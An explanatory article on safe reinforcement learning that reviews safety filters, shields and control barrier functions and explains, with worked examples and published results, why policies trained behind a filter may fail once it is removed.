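# Testing whether a reinforcement-learning policy stays safe when its safety filter is removed

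## Safety filters in reinforcement learning and the question of removing them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and chooses an action. The environment, which may be real or simulated, then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Training runs in episodes. Each episode starts from an initial state and ends after a fixed maximum number of steps, or earlier if, for example, the agent crashes or reaches the goal. The environment then resets.

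Learning about collisions by trial and error can break hardware, so researchers often train with a safety filter, a mechanism outside the learned policy that blocks, replaces or corrects unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. At each step, the policy outputs a proposed action and the environment receives an executed action. An intervention is a step on which the filter makes the two differ, and a violation is a step or event that breaks the stated safety constraint. Terms vary between fields. In aerospace, a safety filter is called run time assurance, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call the proposed and executed actions desired and actual inputs. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, call them uncertified and certified actions.

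After training, engineers can leave the filter on the finished system or remove it. If they remove it, safety depends on what the policy itself has learned, and a training run without safety violations is weak evidence that the policy has learned to act safely.

### What a filter has to guarantee

A filter that checked only for violations in the current state would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A filter therefore has to keep the system inside a smaller set of states, from which it can always avoid a violation. Such a set is called forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays in it at all later times.

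Hobbs and colleagues stress that forward invariance is a property of the closed loop, meaning the physical system together with its controller, and is undefined without a controller. Removing the filter changes the controller from the policy plus the filter to the policy alone, so the original guarantee does not apply to the new loop.

### Shields, backup controllers and projection

A shield is a filter that an algorithm computes from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment, usually for tasks with a finite list of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. Its algorithm treats safety as a game against the environment, which may make any move that a coarse model allows, and keeps only those actions after which the agent can still avoid a violation indefinitely. In one example, a water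 tank holds 100 litres, and up to 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open. Once switched, the valve must hold its setting for three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, which practitioners call action masking. A shield placed after the policy lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses masking, in grid worlds with lava tiles, where the shield marks every action as allowed or forbidden at every training step. A masked policy cannot output a forbidden action, so its training log contains no unsafe proposals, even if the policy would have chosen unsafe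 actions from the full list.

Another design, the "simplex" architecture, switches to a backup controller. A monitor checks the state and the main controller's output, and transfers control to a simpler, trusted controller when safety requires it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which the main controller was a person. An F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies such filters as action replacement. The replacement may come from a failsafe controller or be drawn at random from actions the filter has verified as safe, and it need not resemble the action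 the policy proposed.

A projection filter executes the action that satisfies the constraint and is nearest to the policy's proposal. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues find this action by simulating the system several steps ahead and looking for the smallest change that still leaves a safe path. A version that needs less computation uses a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the state that is non-negative in the safe set. The filter lets h fall no faster than αh per second, where α is a positive constant. The system can therefore approach the boundary of the safe set quickly from far away, but must slow its approach as h shrinks and stop approaching at the boundary, where h = 0.

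Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, write out the projection for a robot whose action is its own velocity v. Let a be the gradient of h, the direction in which h rises fastest, and let b = −αh. The rate of change of h is then a·v, and the safety condition becomes a·v ≥ b. The filter has two cases:

- If a·v ≥ b, the executed action is v.
- Otherwise, the executed action is v + (b − a·v)a/‖a‖².

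In the second case, the formula moves the proposed action along a, the shortest way to the permitted region, and stops at the region's edge, where the product of the corrected action with a is exactly b. This requires no numerical optimisation, which matters when thousands of simulated robots train in parallel. The formula works for one linear constraint, but with many constraints the filter generally has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step. The condition applies to continuous time, whereas training runs in discrete steps. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting lower bound on h still holds in discrete time, with an error term that vanishes as the step gets shorter.

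Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle, h is that distance in metres, and α is 2 per second. Then b is −1, and a is a vector of length 1 pointing away from the obstacle. The policy proposes to drive straight at the obstacle at 3 metres per second, so a·v = −3, which is below b. The filter adds 2 metres per second in the opposite direction, and the robot approaches at 1 metre per second. After a step of 0.1 seconds the gap is 0.4 metres, and the filter now permits only 0.8 metres per second. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the gap never closes. A proposal of 5 metres per second would have produced the same motion. When several unsafe proposals become one executed action in this way, which is called action aliasing, the learner cannot distinguish between them.

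### What a clean training run leaves open

Without the filter, that robot's gap to the obstacle shrinks from 0.5 metres to 0.2 in the first step, and the robot hits the obstacle during the second. With the filter on, the same policy would have had no safety violations.

Filtered training without violations shows that the policy and the filter were safe together, but not whether the policy is safe on its own. Similarly, the F-16's recovery doesn't show that the student was flying safely. Hobbs and colleagues write that the filter's guarantee holds regardless of the chosen main controller. If the filter works, a well-trained policy, a random one and an unconscious pilot all produce zero violations, so the violation count can't be used to distinguish between them.

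Yang and colleagues tested policies with and without a safety filter on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random environments. A policy trained with the filter and no other safety signal succeeded in 98.8% of them with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. This drop is an example of dependence, a marked loss of safety or task success when the filter is removed. A policy trained without a filter succeeded in 51.4%, so the policy trained with the filter did worse without it than one trained the ordinary way. But when Yang and colleagues trained a policy with the same filter and added an intervention penalty, a deduction from the reward whenever the filter has to act, it succeeded in 92.7% of environments without the filter. That is much closer to internalised safety, where the policy's own proposed actions satisfy the constraint over a stated range of situations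 with no filter present.

### What researchers assume about removal

There is no consensus in the literature on whether to remove the filter. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, write that once reinforcement learning has found an optimal policy, "the shield may be discarded", but they recommend keeping it as a run-time monitor when the policy has no safety guarantee of its own. Their experiments do not test removal, because no policy is trained with the shield and then run without it. Instead, a simulated taxiing aircraft follows fixed rules to choose among the actions the shield allows.

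Alshiekh and colleagues argued the opposite in 2017 for shields that overwrite actions. If the learner is punished for each unsafe action it proposes, its final policy may still include some unsafe actions. If it instead receives the ordinary reward for the corrected action, it never has to learn to avoid the unsafe one. They concluded that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

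Several later papers assume the filter will stay in place and evaluate their agents with it active. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) kept the shields active whenever they measured performance, and intended the final shield for permanent use. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent may grow dependent on its filter and perform badly without it, but set the matter aside because they assume the filter stays. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) goes further and treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical to its method, since the policy is supposed to learn to cooperate with it. These designs are coherent, but their results describe the policy and filter together and don't show how the policy would behave alone.

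In the abstract of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) write that a shield can eventually be disabled because agents remain safe after initially learning with it, but in the body they warn that an agent will be overly reliant on a shield that suddenly disappears. Their results support the warning. Over 5,000 episodes, averaged across six grid-based tasks, agents that never had a shield committed 1,023 violations, and agents that kept theirs committed none. Agents whose shield was suddenly switched off after 1,000 episodes committed 502. When the shield was instead phased out, with its probability of acting lowered gradually from 1 to 0, agents committed 5. The agents kept learning after the switch-off, so the count of 502 includes some recovery and does not measure how safe the policy was when the shield was removed.

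*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes closer to a direct test, with experiments that interrupt training every 10,000 steps to run the current policy for 1,000 games without its shield. All the shielded agents earned more reward in training than the unshielded one, but the policies that had received no feedback about unsafe actions failed to learn the safety constraints. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found the same in continuous control. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, they trained teams of simulated robots behind a CBF filter with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm. The resulting policy collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was off.

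### Why anyone would remove the filter

A filter needs computing time and an accurate estimate of the state at every control step. Yang and colleagues point out that on a humanoid robot, processing power is limited and sensor noise makes the state estimate inaccurate. In the worked example above, an estimate of 0.8 metres for a true gap of 0.5 would let the robot approach at 1.6 metres per second instead of 1. Filtering is harder still for teams of robots. The filter that Gadipudi and colleagues use in training needs every robot's state and proposed action in one place, so a robot that sees only its neighbours cannot run it. Any two robots can collide, so twenty robots have 190 pairs to keep apart, and solving the joint problem for them took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the control period. Carr and colleagues add that a shield may be more cautious than the task requires, and that formal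 analysis of the agent is simpler without one. Hobbs and colleagues present run time assurance as added confidence that does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller, so the test is useful even to those who plan to keep the filter.

### The steps of the test

Filter-off evaluation means running the trained policy with its filter switched off and its learning frozen. Any violation that occurs is a residual violation. Filter-on evaluation runs the same frozen policy with the filter active and supplies the comparison. The test proceeds in this order:

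1. Record how training used the filter: its type, the action the learner stored after a correction, any intervention penalty, and whether the filter ever faded out.
2. Choose a benchmark on which a policy without a filter can in fact break the constraint.
3. Choose the policies to compare, including one that trained without a filter.
4. Switch the filter off and change nothing else.
5. Count residual violations over enough episodes, and over enough training seeds (the random starting points of separate training runs), to tell a real difference from chance.
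6. Start further episodes in the states near the boundary that the filter kept out of the training data.
7. Decide whether the policy can run without its filter, and over what range of situations.

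## Why a corrected policy can go on proposing unsafe actions

Reinforcement learning changes a policy only through the rewards and states that follow its actions. A safety filter alters both whenever it intervenes, so the learner may get no sign that a proposed action was unsafe. A policy can therefore finish training without any violations and still drive at obstacles once the filter is removed.

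### What the learner records

After each training step, the learner stores a record with four entries: the state, an action, the reward and the next state.

The reward and the next state result from the executed action. If the learner stores the proposed action beside them, it credits an unsafe proposal with the results of the corrected action. If the learner stores the executed action, it has no record of the unsafe proposal, whose estimated value then depends on how the learner generalises from other actions. Masking leaves no record either. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* points out that an unsafe action can look like a safe alternative if it receives no negative reward.

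Filtered training for robots commonly uses actor-critic algorithms, which train two neural networks. The actor is the policy. The critic, written q(x, u), estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action u in state x. The learner fits the critic to the stored records, then moves the policy's action in the direction in which q rises. For a deterministic policy π with parameters θ, the update direction is the average over visited states of

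∇θ π(x) · ∇u q(x, u)

The critic's gradient, ∇u q, gives the direction in which changing the action would raise the estimated reward fastest, and ∇θ π converts that direction into a change in the policy's parameters. If the critic is flat in some direction, it gives the policy no signal to change its proposed actions in that direction, however unsafe they are.

### Action aliasing

Suppose an agent is 0.5 metres from a wall. Its CBF filter again uses the gap in metres as h, but α is now 1 per second, so the agent may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The reward for each step is the executed approach speed.

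Whether the policy proposes 0.6 or 2.0 metres per second, the filter executes 0.5. Either proposal earns a reward of 0.5 and leaves a gap of 0.45 metres after a step of 0.1 seconds, so the two records differ only in the proposed action. Without the filter, an agent holding 0.6 metres per second would reach the wall in 0.83 seconds, and one holding 2.0 would reach it in 0.25 seconds.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, give the general condition for this action aliasing. They assume that the safe actions in a given state form a convex set, meaning that every action on a straight line between two safe actions is also safe. Take a point b on the edge of that set. The normal cone at b contains every direction n that points straight out of the set there, or formally every n for which n·(s − b) ≤ 0 for all safe actions s. Any unsafe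 proposal of the form b + ζn, with ζ > 0, has b as its nearest safe action. To see why, compare its squared distance to some other safe action s:

‖b + ζn − s‖² = ‖b − s‖² + 2ζ n·(b − s) + ζ²‖n‖²

The middle term is nonnegative by the definition of the cone, so the total exceeds ζ²‖n‖², the squared distance to b. The filter therefore maps every proposal along n to b, however large ζ is.

At the wall, the safe set is every approach speed up to 0.5, and the cone at its edge contains the single direction "faster". When the agent moves in a plane, the cone can be much wider. If an agent is 0.5 metres from two walls that meet at a right angle, it may approach each at up to 0.5 metres per second. The filter changes every proposal that exceeds both limits, such as (0.6, 2.0) or (3.0, 0.7), to (0.5, 0.5). A corner of the safe set therefore gives the same corrected action for a wider range of unsafe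 proposals than a point on a flat edge does.

### The filter as part of the environment

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to include a projection filter in training. One of them, safe environment reinforcement learning, treats the filter as part of the environment. The learning algorithm is unchanged, the policy may output unsafe actions, and the critic learns the value of the proposed actions from data alone.

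Two aliased proposals lead to the same reward and next state, so their true values are equal. At the wall, for example, q(0.5 m, 0.6) = q(0.5 m, 2.0). An accurate critic therefore has no slope between them, and it gives a policy that proposes 2.0 no gradient towards 0.5.

To illustrate this, Markgraf and colleagues took one state of a simulated quadrotor that has to hover in place, fitted a critic to random actions in that state, and then improved the policy's action for 50 steps. Without a filter, the action moved to the best one available, which was safe. With the filter inside the environment, the proposed actions never entered the safe set, and even after correction they did not reach the best action. The hovering position is safe, so the task was not drawing the policy towards unsafe actions.

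The flatness depends on an accurate critic. A neural network fitted to limited data will have some slope where the true values are equal, and Markgraf and colleagues note that such errors may help the policy leave the unsafe region. But Gadipudi and colleagues argue that aliasing lets actor-critic methods overvalue unsafe proposals, and that this is why their soft actor-critic policy almost always collided once its filter was off.

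The usual remedy is an intervention penalty that grows with the size of the correction. At the wall, the filter corrects a proposal of 0.6 by 0.1 and a proposal of 2.0 by 1.5. Deducting those amounts leaves rewards of 0.4 and −1.0, while a proposal of exactly 0.5 keeps its full reward of 0.5. The critic's estimate now falls as the proposal rises from 0.5 to 2.0, so training pushes the policy to slow down. A fixed deduction for every intervention would make both corrected proposals worse than a proposal of 0.5, but the critic's estimate would still be flat between 0.6 and 2.0 and would not push the policy towards smaller violations.

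Many studies, including this one, deduct the squared distance multiplied by a weight w. With w = 1, the deduction is only 0.01 for the slight overshoot but a heavy 2.25 for the reckless proposal.

### The filter as the last layer of the policy

In safe policy reinforcement learning, the projection is the final layer of the policy network, so the policy as a whole can output only safe actions. The critic learns the values of executed actions and does not have to fit a flat region. However, the learner must now differentiate through the projection to find how each parameter affects the reward. By the chain rule, the policy's gradient is the network's own gradient multiplied by the Jacobian of the projection, the matrix describing how the executed action changes when the proposed action changes slightly.

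For an aliased proposal, part of the Jacobian is zero. At the wall, the executed speed is the smaller of the proposal and 0.5. Its derivative is 1 below the limit and 0 above it, so for a proposal of 0.6 or 2.0 the learner multiplies the critic's gradient by zero. In a plane, with one wall straight ahead, the Jacobian has a 0 for motion towards the wall and a 1 for motion along it, so the policy can still learn to steer sideways but not to slow down. In the corner between two walls, both entries are zero and the policy learns nothing from that state. A matrix that maps some directions to zero in this way is called rank-deficient. The policy's gradient in those directions is exactly zero, however accurate the critic is.

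A penalty in the reward cannot fix the Jacobian. One established method adds the squared correction directly to the policy's loss, but this moves proposals only to the edge of the safe set and does not account for their later consequences. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts future penalties from the raw proposal, bypassing the projection. In their illustrations, it brings the policy into the interior of the safe set. With the added layer, training in either version took roughly 3 to 12 times as long as with the filter in the environment.

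For some algorithms, the choice between the two formulations makes no difference. One is advantage actor-critic (A2C), which uses a randomised policy and a critic that estimates the value of states alone. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, from the same starting parameters, both formulations give A2C identical updates at every step.

### How often trained policies still need correction

Markgraf and colleagues tested both formulations on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, hovering a quadrotor, steering a point-like "seeker" around three obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used A2C and TD3, a deterministic algorithm. They trained each combination seven times and evaluated each run with ten random seeds. The table gives the average number of interventions, followed by the average return, for policies trained without a penalty. Returns nearer zero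 are better.

| Task | TD3, filter in environment | TD3, filter in policy | A2C, either formulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 / −11.5 | 4.1 / −10.5 | 170.0 / −177.1 |
| Quadrotor | 194.2 / −49.4 | 199.7 / −66.3 | 199.9 / −66.1 |
| Seeker | 83.9 / −34.2 | 81.7 / −51.3 | 56.9 / −19.5 |
| Building energy | 17.2 / −16.1 | 23.0 / −26.5 | 17.5 / −14.1 |

The quadrotor intervention counts cluster just under 200, with very little spread for two of the three policies. This suggests that an episode lasts 200 steps and that the filter corrected nearly all of them, even though good performance and safety require similar actions in this task. The same is true of the pendulum, where TD3 trained with the filter in the environment learned to propose safe actions almost always. So a policy trained with a filter can learn to act safely, but agreement between task and constraint does not guarantee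 that it will. The algorithm also matters, since A2C needed 170 interventions on the same pendulum.

With TD3, placing the filter in the policy gave worse returns on every task except the pendulum, and several of those runs failed to converge. This fits the theory, in which the filter's Jacobian always removes the gradient in some directions, while an imperfect critic may keep some slope there. Penalties had mixed effects. With the filter in the environment, the heaviest penalty cut TD3's interventions to 46 on the quadrotor but raised them to 97 on the seeker.

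These experiments kept the filter on throughout. An intervention count measures how often a policy proposes unsafe actions in the states the filter allows it to reach, and it counts small and large corrections equally. The figure of 194 therefore cannot be converted into a crash rate for the quadrotor flying without its filter.

### Missing states near the boundary

Aliasing leaves the learner with wrong or missing information about actions in states it has visited. The filter also determines which states the learner visits.

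In the wall example, each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the policy always proposes 2.0 metres per second. Every training episode starts 0.5 metres from the wall and lasts ten steps. With the filter on, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the episode ends 0.17 metres from the wall and the training data contain no closer state. With the filter off, the same policy is 0.3 metres away after one step and 0.1 metres away after two. It has no training data for states that close, and it hits the wall during the third step.

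Gadipudi and colleagues describe the same gap in their robot teams. Their filter keeps a margin around each obstacle, 7.5 centimetres for the robots that set their own velocity directly, and they prove that those robots never enter it during filtered training. For robots with momentum, training rarely includes states in which a robot is coasting towards an obstacle too fast. The reward function deducts 30 points for hitting an obstacle or another robot and 10 for hitting a wall, but these deductions never occur while the filter is on, so increasing them would have changed nothing.

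Neither an intervention penalty nor storing executed actions fills this gap. The penalty applies only in states the learner reaches. Gadipudi and colleagues tried implicit Q-learning, which evaluates only actions present in the data and so avoids the overvalued proposals. On its own, it collided far less often than soft actor-critic, but still in 8% of episodes.

The two problems can compound each other. For robots that set their own velocity, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that a run without the filter follows the filtered run exactly for as long as the policy's proposals satisfy the filter's constraints. Aliasing can make the policy propose an unsafe action in a familiar state, and executing that action takes it to an unfamiliar one. An error that the filter would have corrected in one step can then lead to further errors.

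### Penalties that arrive before the harm

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer and colleagues offer another possible explanation for why penalised agents in the game of Snake still learned less about safety than agents with no shield. They suggest that the safety objective is harder to learn when the penalised action is far from the actual trouble. A snake chooses its direction at crossings, and the shield blocks a turn if the risk of a collision within the next several steps is too high. The paper's "informed" shields deduct 100 points for every action they block, so the penalty comes at the crossing, whereas any crash would come further down the corridor. An agent with no shield loses 100 points in the crash itself, and learning then carries that loss back to the moves that led there.

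No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of timing, and there are reasons to doubt the conjecture. An early penalty is usually easier to learn from than a late one, because the learner does not have to work out which earlier move caused it. The difficulty could instead come from the size of the penalty. Under the strictest threshold, a turn with a 2% risk of a crash incurs the same 100-point penalty as a turn that makes a crash certain, although the expected loss at 2% risk is only 2 points. The comparison between thresholds also seems to count against the conjecture. The agent learned less from a shield that penalised only turns with more than a 50% risk, which are presumably closer to the harm, than from one that penalised any risk above 1%. However, the stricter shield also gave out more penalties, so this comparison does not settle whether timing matters.

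### Unsafe proposals that cost nothing, and some that pay

In the cases above, training fails to push the policy towards safe proposals. In other cases, an unsafe proposal is as good as a safe one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that their two formulations have the same optimal value. Their proof starts from the best safe behaviour and assigns to each safe action any proposal that the filter would turn into it, so an optimal policy can still propose unsafe actions. At the wall, the reward does not favour a policy that proposes 0.5 over one that proposes 2.0, and both are optimal.

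Two other optimality results also apply only to the actions that come out of the filter and do not require the policy's proposals to be safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a policy can train with no knowledge of the filter and still reach the best return available under it. *Turning Safety into Competence* proves that, with ideal filters, the best strategies for a filtered contest between two robots are also the best among safe strategies, so no safe opponent can exploit them.

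Training can also reward unsafe proposals more than safe ones. Suppose the agent at the wall explores by adding random noise to its intended speed, 0.2 metres per second up or down with equal chance. If it intends 0.5, the fastest safe speed, it executes 0.3 half the time and 0.5 the other half, so its average reward is 0.4. If it intends 0.7, it proposes either 0.5 or 0.9, the filter executes both as 0.5, and the average reward is 0.5. The unsafe intention gets 25% more reward because the noise never slows the agent below 0.5 and proposals above the limit aren't penalised. A learner that maximises reward will therefore raise its intended speed to 0.7. If the filter and the noise are then switched off, the agent will approach the wall at 0.7, which is above the safe limit of 0.5.

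A whole strategy can become rewarding in the same way. In one version of the Snake experiments, the reward encouraged agents to win by cutting off their opponent, which requires moving dangerously close. All the shielded agents learned to rely on this tactic in training, when the shield was there to prevent the collisions that make it risky.

Whether a learner adapts to its filter depends partly on the algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what happens when something overrides a policy's choices during training. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and keep those that earn more reward, optimise for the environment with the overrides included, so they have an incentive to exploit or evade a filter. Q-learning, if it credits each reward to the executed action, optimises for the policy that would be best if nothing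 overrode it. That is the right target for a policy that will run without its filter, provided that the reward punishes violations. But Q-learning is guaranteed to reach this target only if it keeps trying every action in every state, and a filter that always blocks the dangerous actions prevents this.

Any penalty that grows with the correction will favour a safe proposal over an unsafe one that earns the same reward, but if the unsafe proposal earns more, the penalty has to exceed the extra reward. For the noisy agent at the wall, a squared penalty with a weight of 2 lowers the best intended speed only from 0.7 to 0.55, which is still unsafe. Lowering it to the limit takes a weight of 2.5.

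## Recording how the filter was used in training

Policies trained on the same task with the same algorithm and filter can behave very differently once the filter is off. In one simulated spacecraft-docking task, three groups of policies docked without the filter in 46%, 34% and 0% of episodes. Their training differed only in which action the learner stored after an intervention and in whether the intervention reduced the reward. The first step of the test is therefore to describe the training set-up, because a filter-off result means little without that description.

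The docking results come from Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study changes one part of a system at a time to see which ones matter. Hamilton and colleagues began theirs after using the original code to try to replicate earlier work on safe reinforcement learning. Some of that work had given the safe method easier starting states than its competitors, tuned only the safe method's settings, or made the competitors learn how to continue after a crash. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

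### 880 policies, with the filter on and off

The study used two learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from actions the current policy has just chosen. SAC is off-policy, so it can also learn from older data or from actions that something else chose.

There were three simulated tasks. In the first, the policy has to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright for 200 steps. The other two are docking tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three. A spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another craft and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. Arriving faster counts as a crash. The filter's main constraint is a speed limit that falls with the distance d in metres:

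speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 d

The limit is 0.41 metres per second at a distance of 100 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. A craft can obey the limit throughout its approach and still crash by arriving at 0.22 metres per second, so docking successfully and obeying the limit are separate outcomes.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, using ten training seeds for each of 88 configurations. Each of the two docking tasks used two algorithms, four filter types and five training set-ups, for 80 configurations in total. The pendulum task used the same two algorithms with one filter type and four set-ups, which added 8. The team froze each final policy and evaluated it over 100 episodes, both with the filter on and with it off.

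### Five training set-ups

The table lists the five set-ups. The last two columns give the docking success of PPO policies with the filter on and off, respectively. These set-ups use an "implicit simplex" filter, which simulates the future to decide when to switch to a backup controller.

| Training set-up | Stored action | Deduction from reward | 2D docking | 3D docking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | proposed | none | 73% → 27% | 35% → 27% |
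| No filter, violation penalty | proposed | for each violation | 91% → 93% | 81% → 79% |
| Filter, no penalty | proposed | none | 92% → 34% | 50% → 44% |
| Filter, intervention penalty | proposed | for each intervention | 73% → 46% | 89% → 92% |
| Filter, corrected action | executed | none | 2% → 0% | 3% → 0% |

The study describes a sixth set-up but leaves it for future work. It would estimate what the blocked action would have led to and store that estimate as an extra record, so the learner would have some information about unsafe actions without carrying them out.

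In 2D docking, policies trained with the filter lost most of their success when it was removed, and an intervention penalty during training reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. In 3D docking, policies trained with the penalty did as well without the filter as with it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on run time assurance. They attribute the variation to the training seed and add that a penalty makes dependence less likely. The pendulum results did not help answer the question, because PPO policies trained with the filter, with or without the penalty, kept the pendulum upright in every episode, even after the filter was removed.

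Their evidence for the role of the seed is the wide spread around some averages, such as ±0.47 around the success rate of 0.34. But any yes-or-no outcome that occurs 34% of the time has a standard deviation of √(0.34 × 0.66) = 0.47. The figure would be the same if all ten seeds produced mediocre policies or if three produced good policies and seven bad ones. Distinguishing these cases would require separate results for each seed.

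In the first row of the table, for 2D docking, policies that had never trained with a filter fell from 73% with one to 27% without it, although Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can form only in agents that train with run time assurance. A filter that slows a reckless craft will help any reckless policy, however it was trained. Policies that had trained with the filter did slightly better than these when it was removed, at 34%.

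A penalty for breaking the speed limit made a much larger difference. Policies trained with this penalty and no filter docked alone in 93% of episodes. The study ranks this set-up first and concludes that reward design generally matters more than safe exploration. The set-up needs real violations during training, so the study recommends a filter with an intervention penalty where those are unacceptable.

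The two penalties also differed in size. In the docking task, a policy lost at least 0.1 points for each step above the speed limit but 0.001 for each intervention, and it earned 1 point for docking. The penalised 2D policies triggered the implicit simplex filter about 108 times per episode. The resulting penalties totalled only about 0.1 points, so they gave little incentive to avoid triggering the filter.

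### Four kinds of filter

Hamilton and colleagues sort filters by two properties. The first is how the filter determines whether an action is safe. An explicit filter uses a formula for the safe set that its designer fixed in advance. An implicit filter simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over after the proposed action, and accepts the action if the simulated path stays safe. The pendulum's implicit filter simulates up to 100 steps.

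The second property is how the filter intervenes. A simplex filter switches to the backup controller, while an active set invariance filter (ASIF) is a projection filter. The next table gives PPO's docking success for each type, with the filter on and then off.

| Filter type | 2D, no penalty | 2D, penalty | 3D, no penalty | 3D, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% | 60% → 55% | 94% → 93% |
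| Explicit ASIF | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% | 68% → 54% | 89% → 89% |
| Implicit simplex | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% | 50% → 44% | 89% → 92% |
| Implicit ASIF | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% | 3% → 0% | 3% → 0% |

Hamilton and colleagues rank explicit simplex first, and their table supports this: success barely changed in any column for that filter. They explain that a simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the policy free to explore and produces more varied data. An ASIF filter starts correcting earlier and steers the agent away from the boundary. However, the explicit simplex policies that docked without the filter in 83% of 2D episodes also broke the speed limit on about 155 steps per episode. With the penalty, that number fell to about one.

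The returns suggest another reason for the ranking. Evaluation counted every penalty, including those left out of training. With the explicit simplex filter on, the unpenalised 2D policies averaged −22.5 points per episode. Their 242 interventions can account for only 0.24 points of that loss. Nearly all the rest must come from the penalty for speeding, so the craft was often above the limit even with the filter on. With the implicit simplex filter, the 2D average was +2.0, which is too high for such violations to have occurred.

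The study's list of rewards implies that policies penalised for interventions were also penalised for speeding during training. If so, a policy behind the explicit simplex filter sometimes broke the speed limit and received a penalty a hundred times larger than the one for an intervention. In 2D, a policy behind the implicit simplex filter received only the intervention penalty. In 3D, the implicit simplex filter also allowed speeding, with an average return of −33 for unpenalised policies, and the penalised policies learned to dock without the filter. Explicit simplex may therefore have trained better policies partly because it failed to prevent some violations.

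The bottom row has a simpler explanation. With the implicit ASIF filter on in 3D docking, all three filtered set-ups produced the same average return, episode length and success rate to four decimal places. The filter intervened on nearly all of the 727 steps in an average episode, so it must have been flying the craft by itself. It also cut the docking rate of policies trained with the violation penalty and no filter from 80% of episodes to 3%. The row therefore reflects a problem with this one filter and is not evidence against implicit ASIF filters in general.

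Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, and that PPO gained more from training with a filter. The comparison is weak because SAC hardly learned to dock. Its best success rate without a filter was 4%, in part because the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind. Removing the filter could therefore barely lower SAC's success rate, but it did lower its return, which fell from 0.5 to −49 in 2D docking with the implicit simplex filter and no penalty. Gadipudi and colleagues also trained their robot teams with SAC, and the teams nearly always collided once the filter was removed. These results show that an off-policy algorithm such as SAC can also produce policies that depend on the filter.

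All of this evidence comes from three simple simulations, two of which are versions of the same docking problem. The study used them because its authors knew of no other environments with a ready-made run time assurance system.

### Which action the learner stores

PPO did worst with the corrected-action set-up, which stores the executed action. In all eight docking comparisons, PPO policies trained this way never docked without the filter. On the pendulum, the filter intervened about 28 times per episode, and without it the policies kept the pendulum up for an average of only 65 of the 200 steps. SAC policies trained with the same set-up kept it up for nearly the whole episode, with or without the filter.

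Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give a rule that fits this contrast: on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action, while off-policy algorithms may store either. The reason lies in how PPO learns. A PPO policy for continuous control outputs an average action and adds random noise to it. After each batch of experience, the update makes a stored action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. With an average action m and noise of standard deviation s, the pull of a stored action u on the average is proportional to

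(u − m)/s²

The agent at the wall has a limit of 0.5 metres per second. If its policy proposes 2.0 on average, with s = 0.2, a proposal of 1.8 has a pull of −0.2/0.04 = −5. If the filter executes 0.5 and the learner stores that speed, the pull is −37.5, although the policy would almost never have chosen 0.5 itself. This pushes the policy hard towards the safe speed when the outcome is better than expected, and just as hard towards higher speeds when it is worse. PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy but does not correct the direction.

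Hamilton and colleagues offer a different explanation, that frequent interventions near the boundary kept PPO from exploring alternatives. Both explanations could be true, but a lack of exploration alone cannot explain why PPO did so much better with the same filters when it stored the proposed action.

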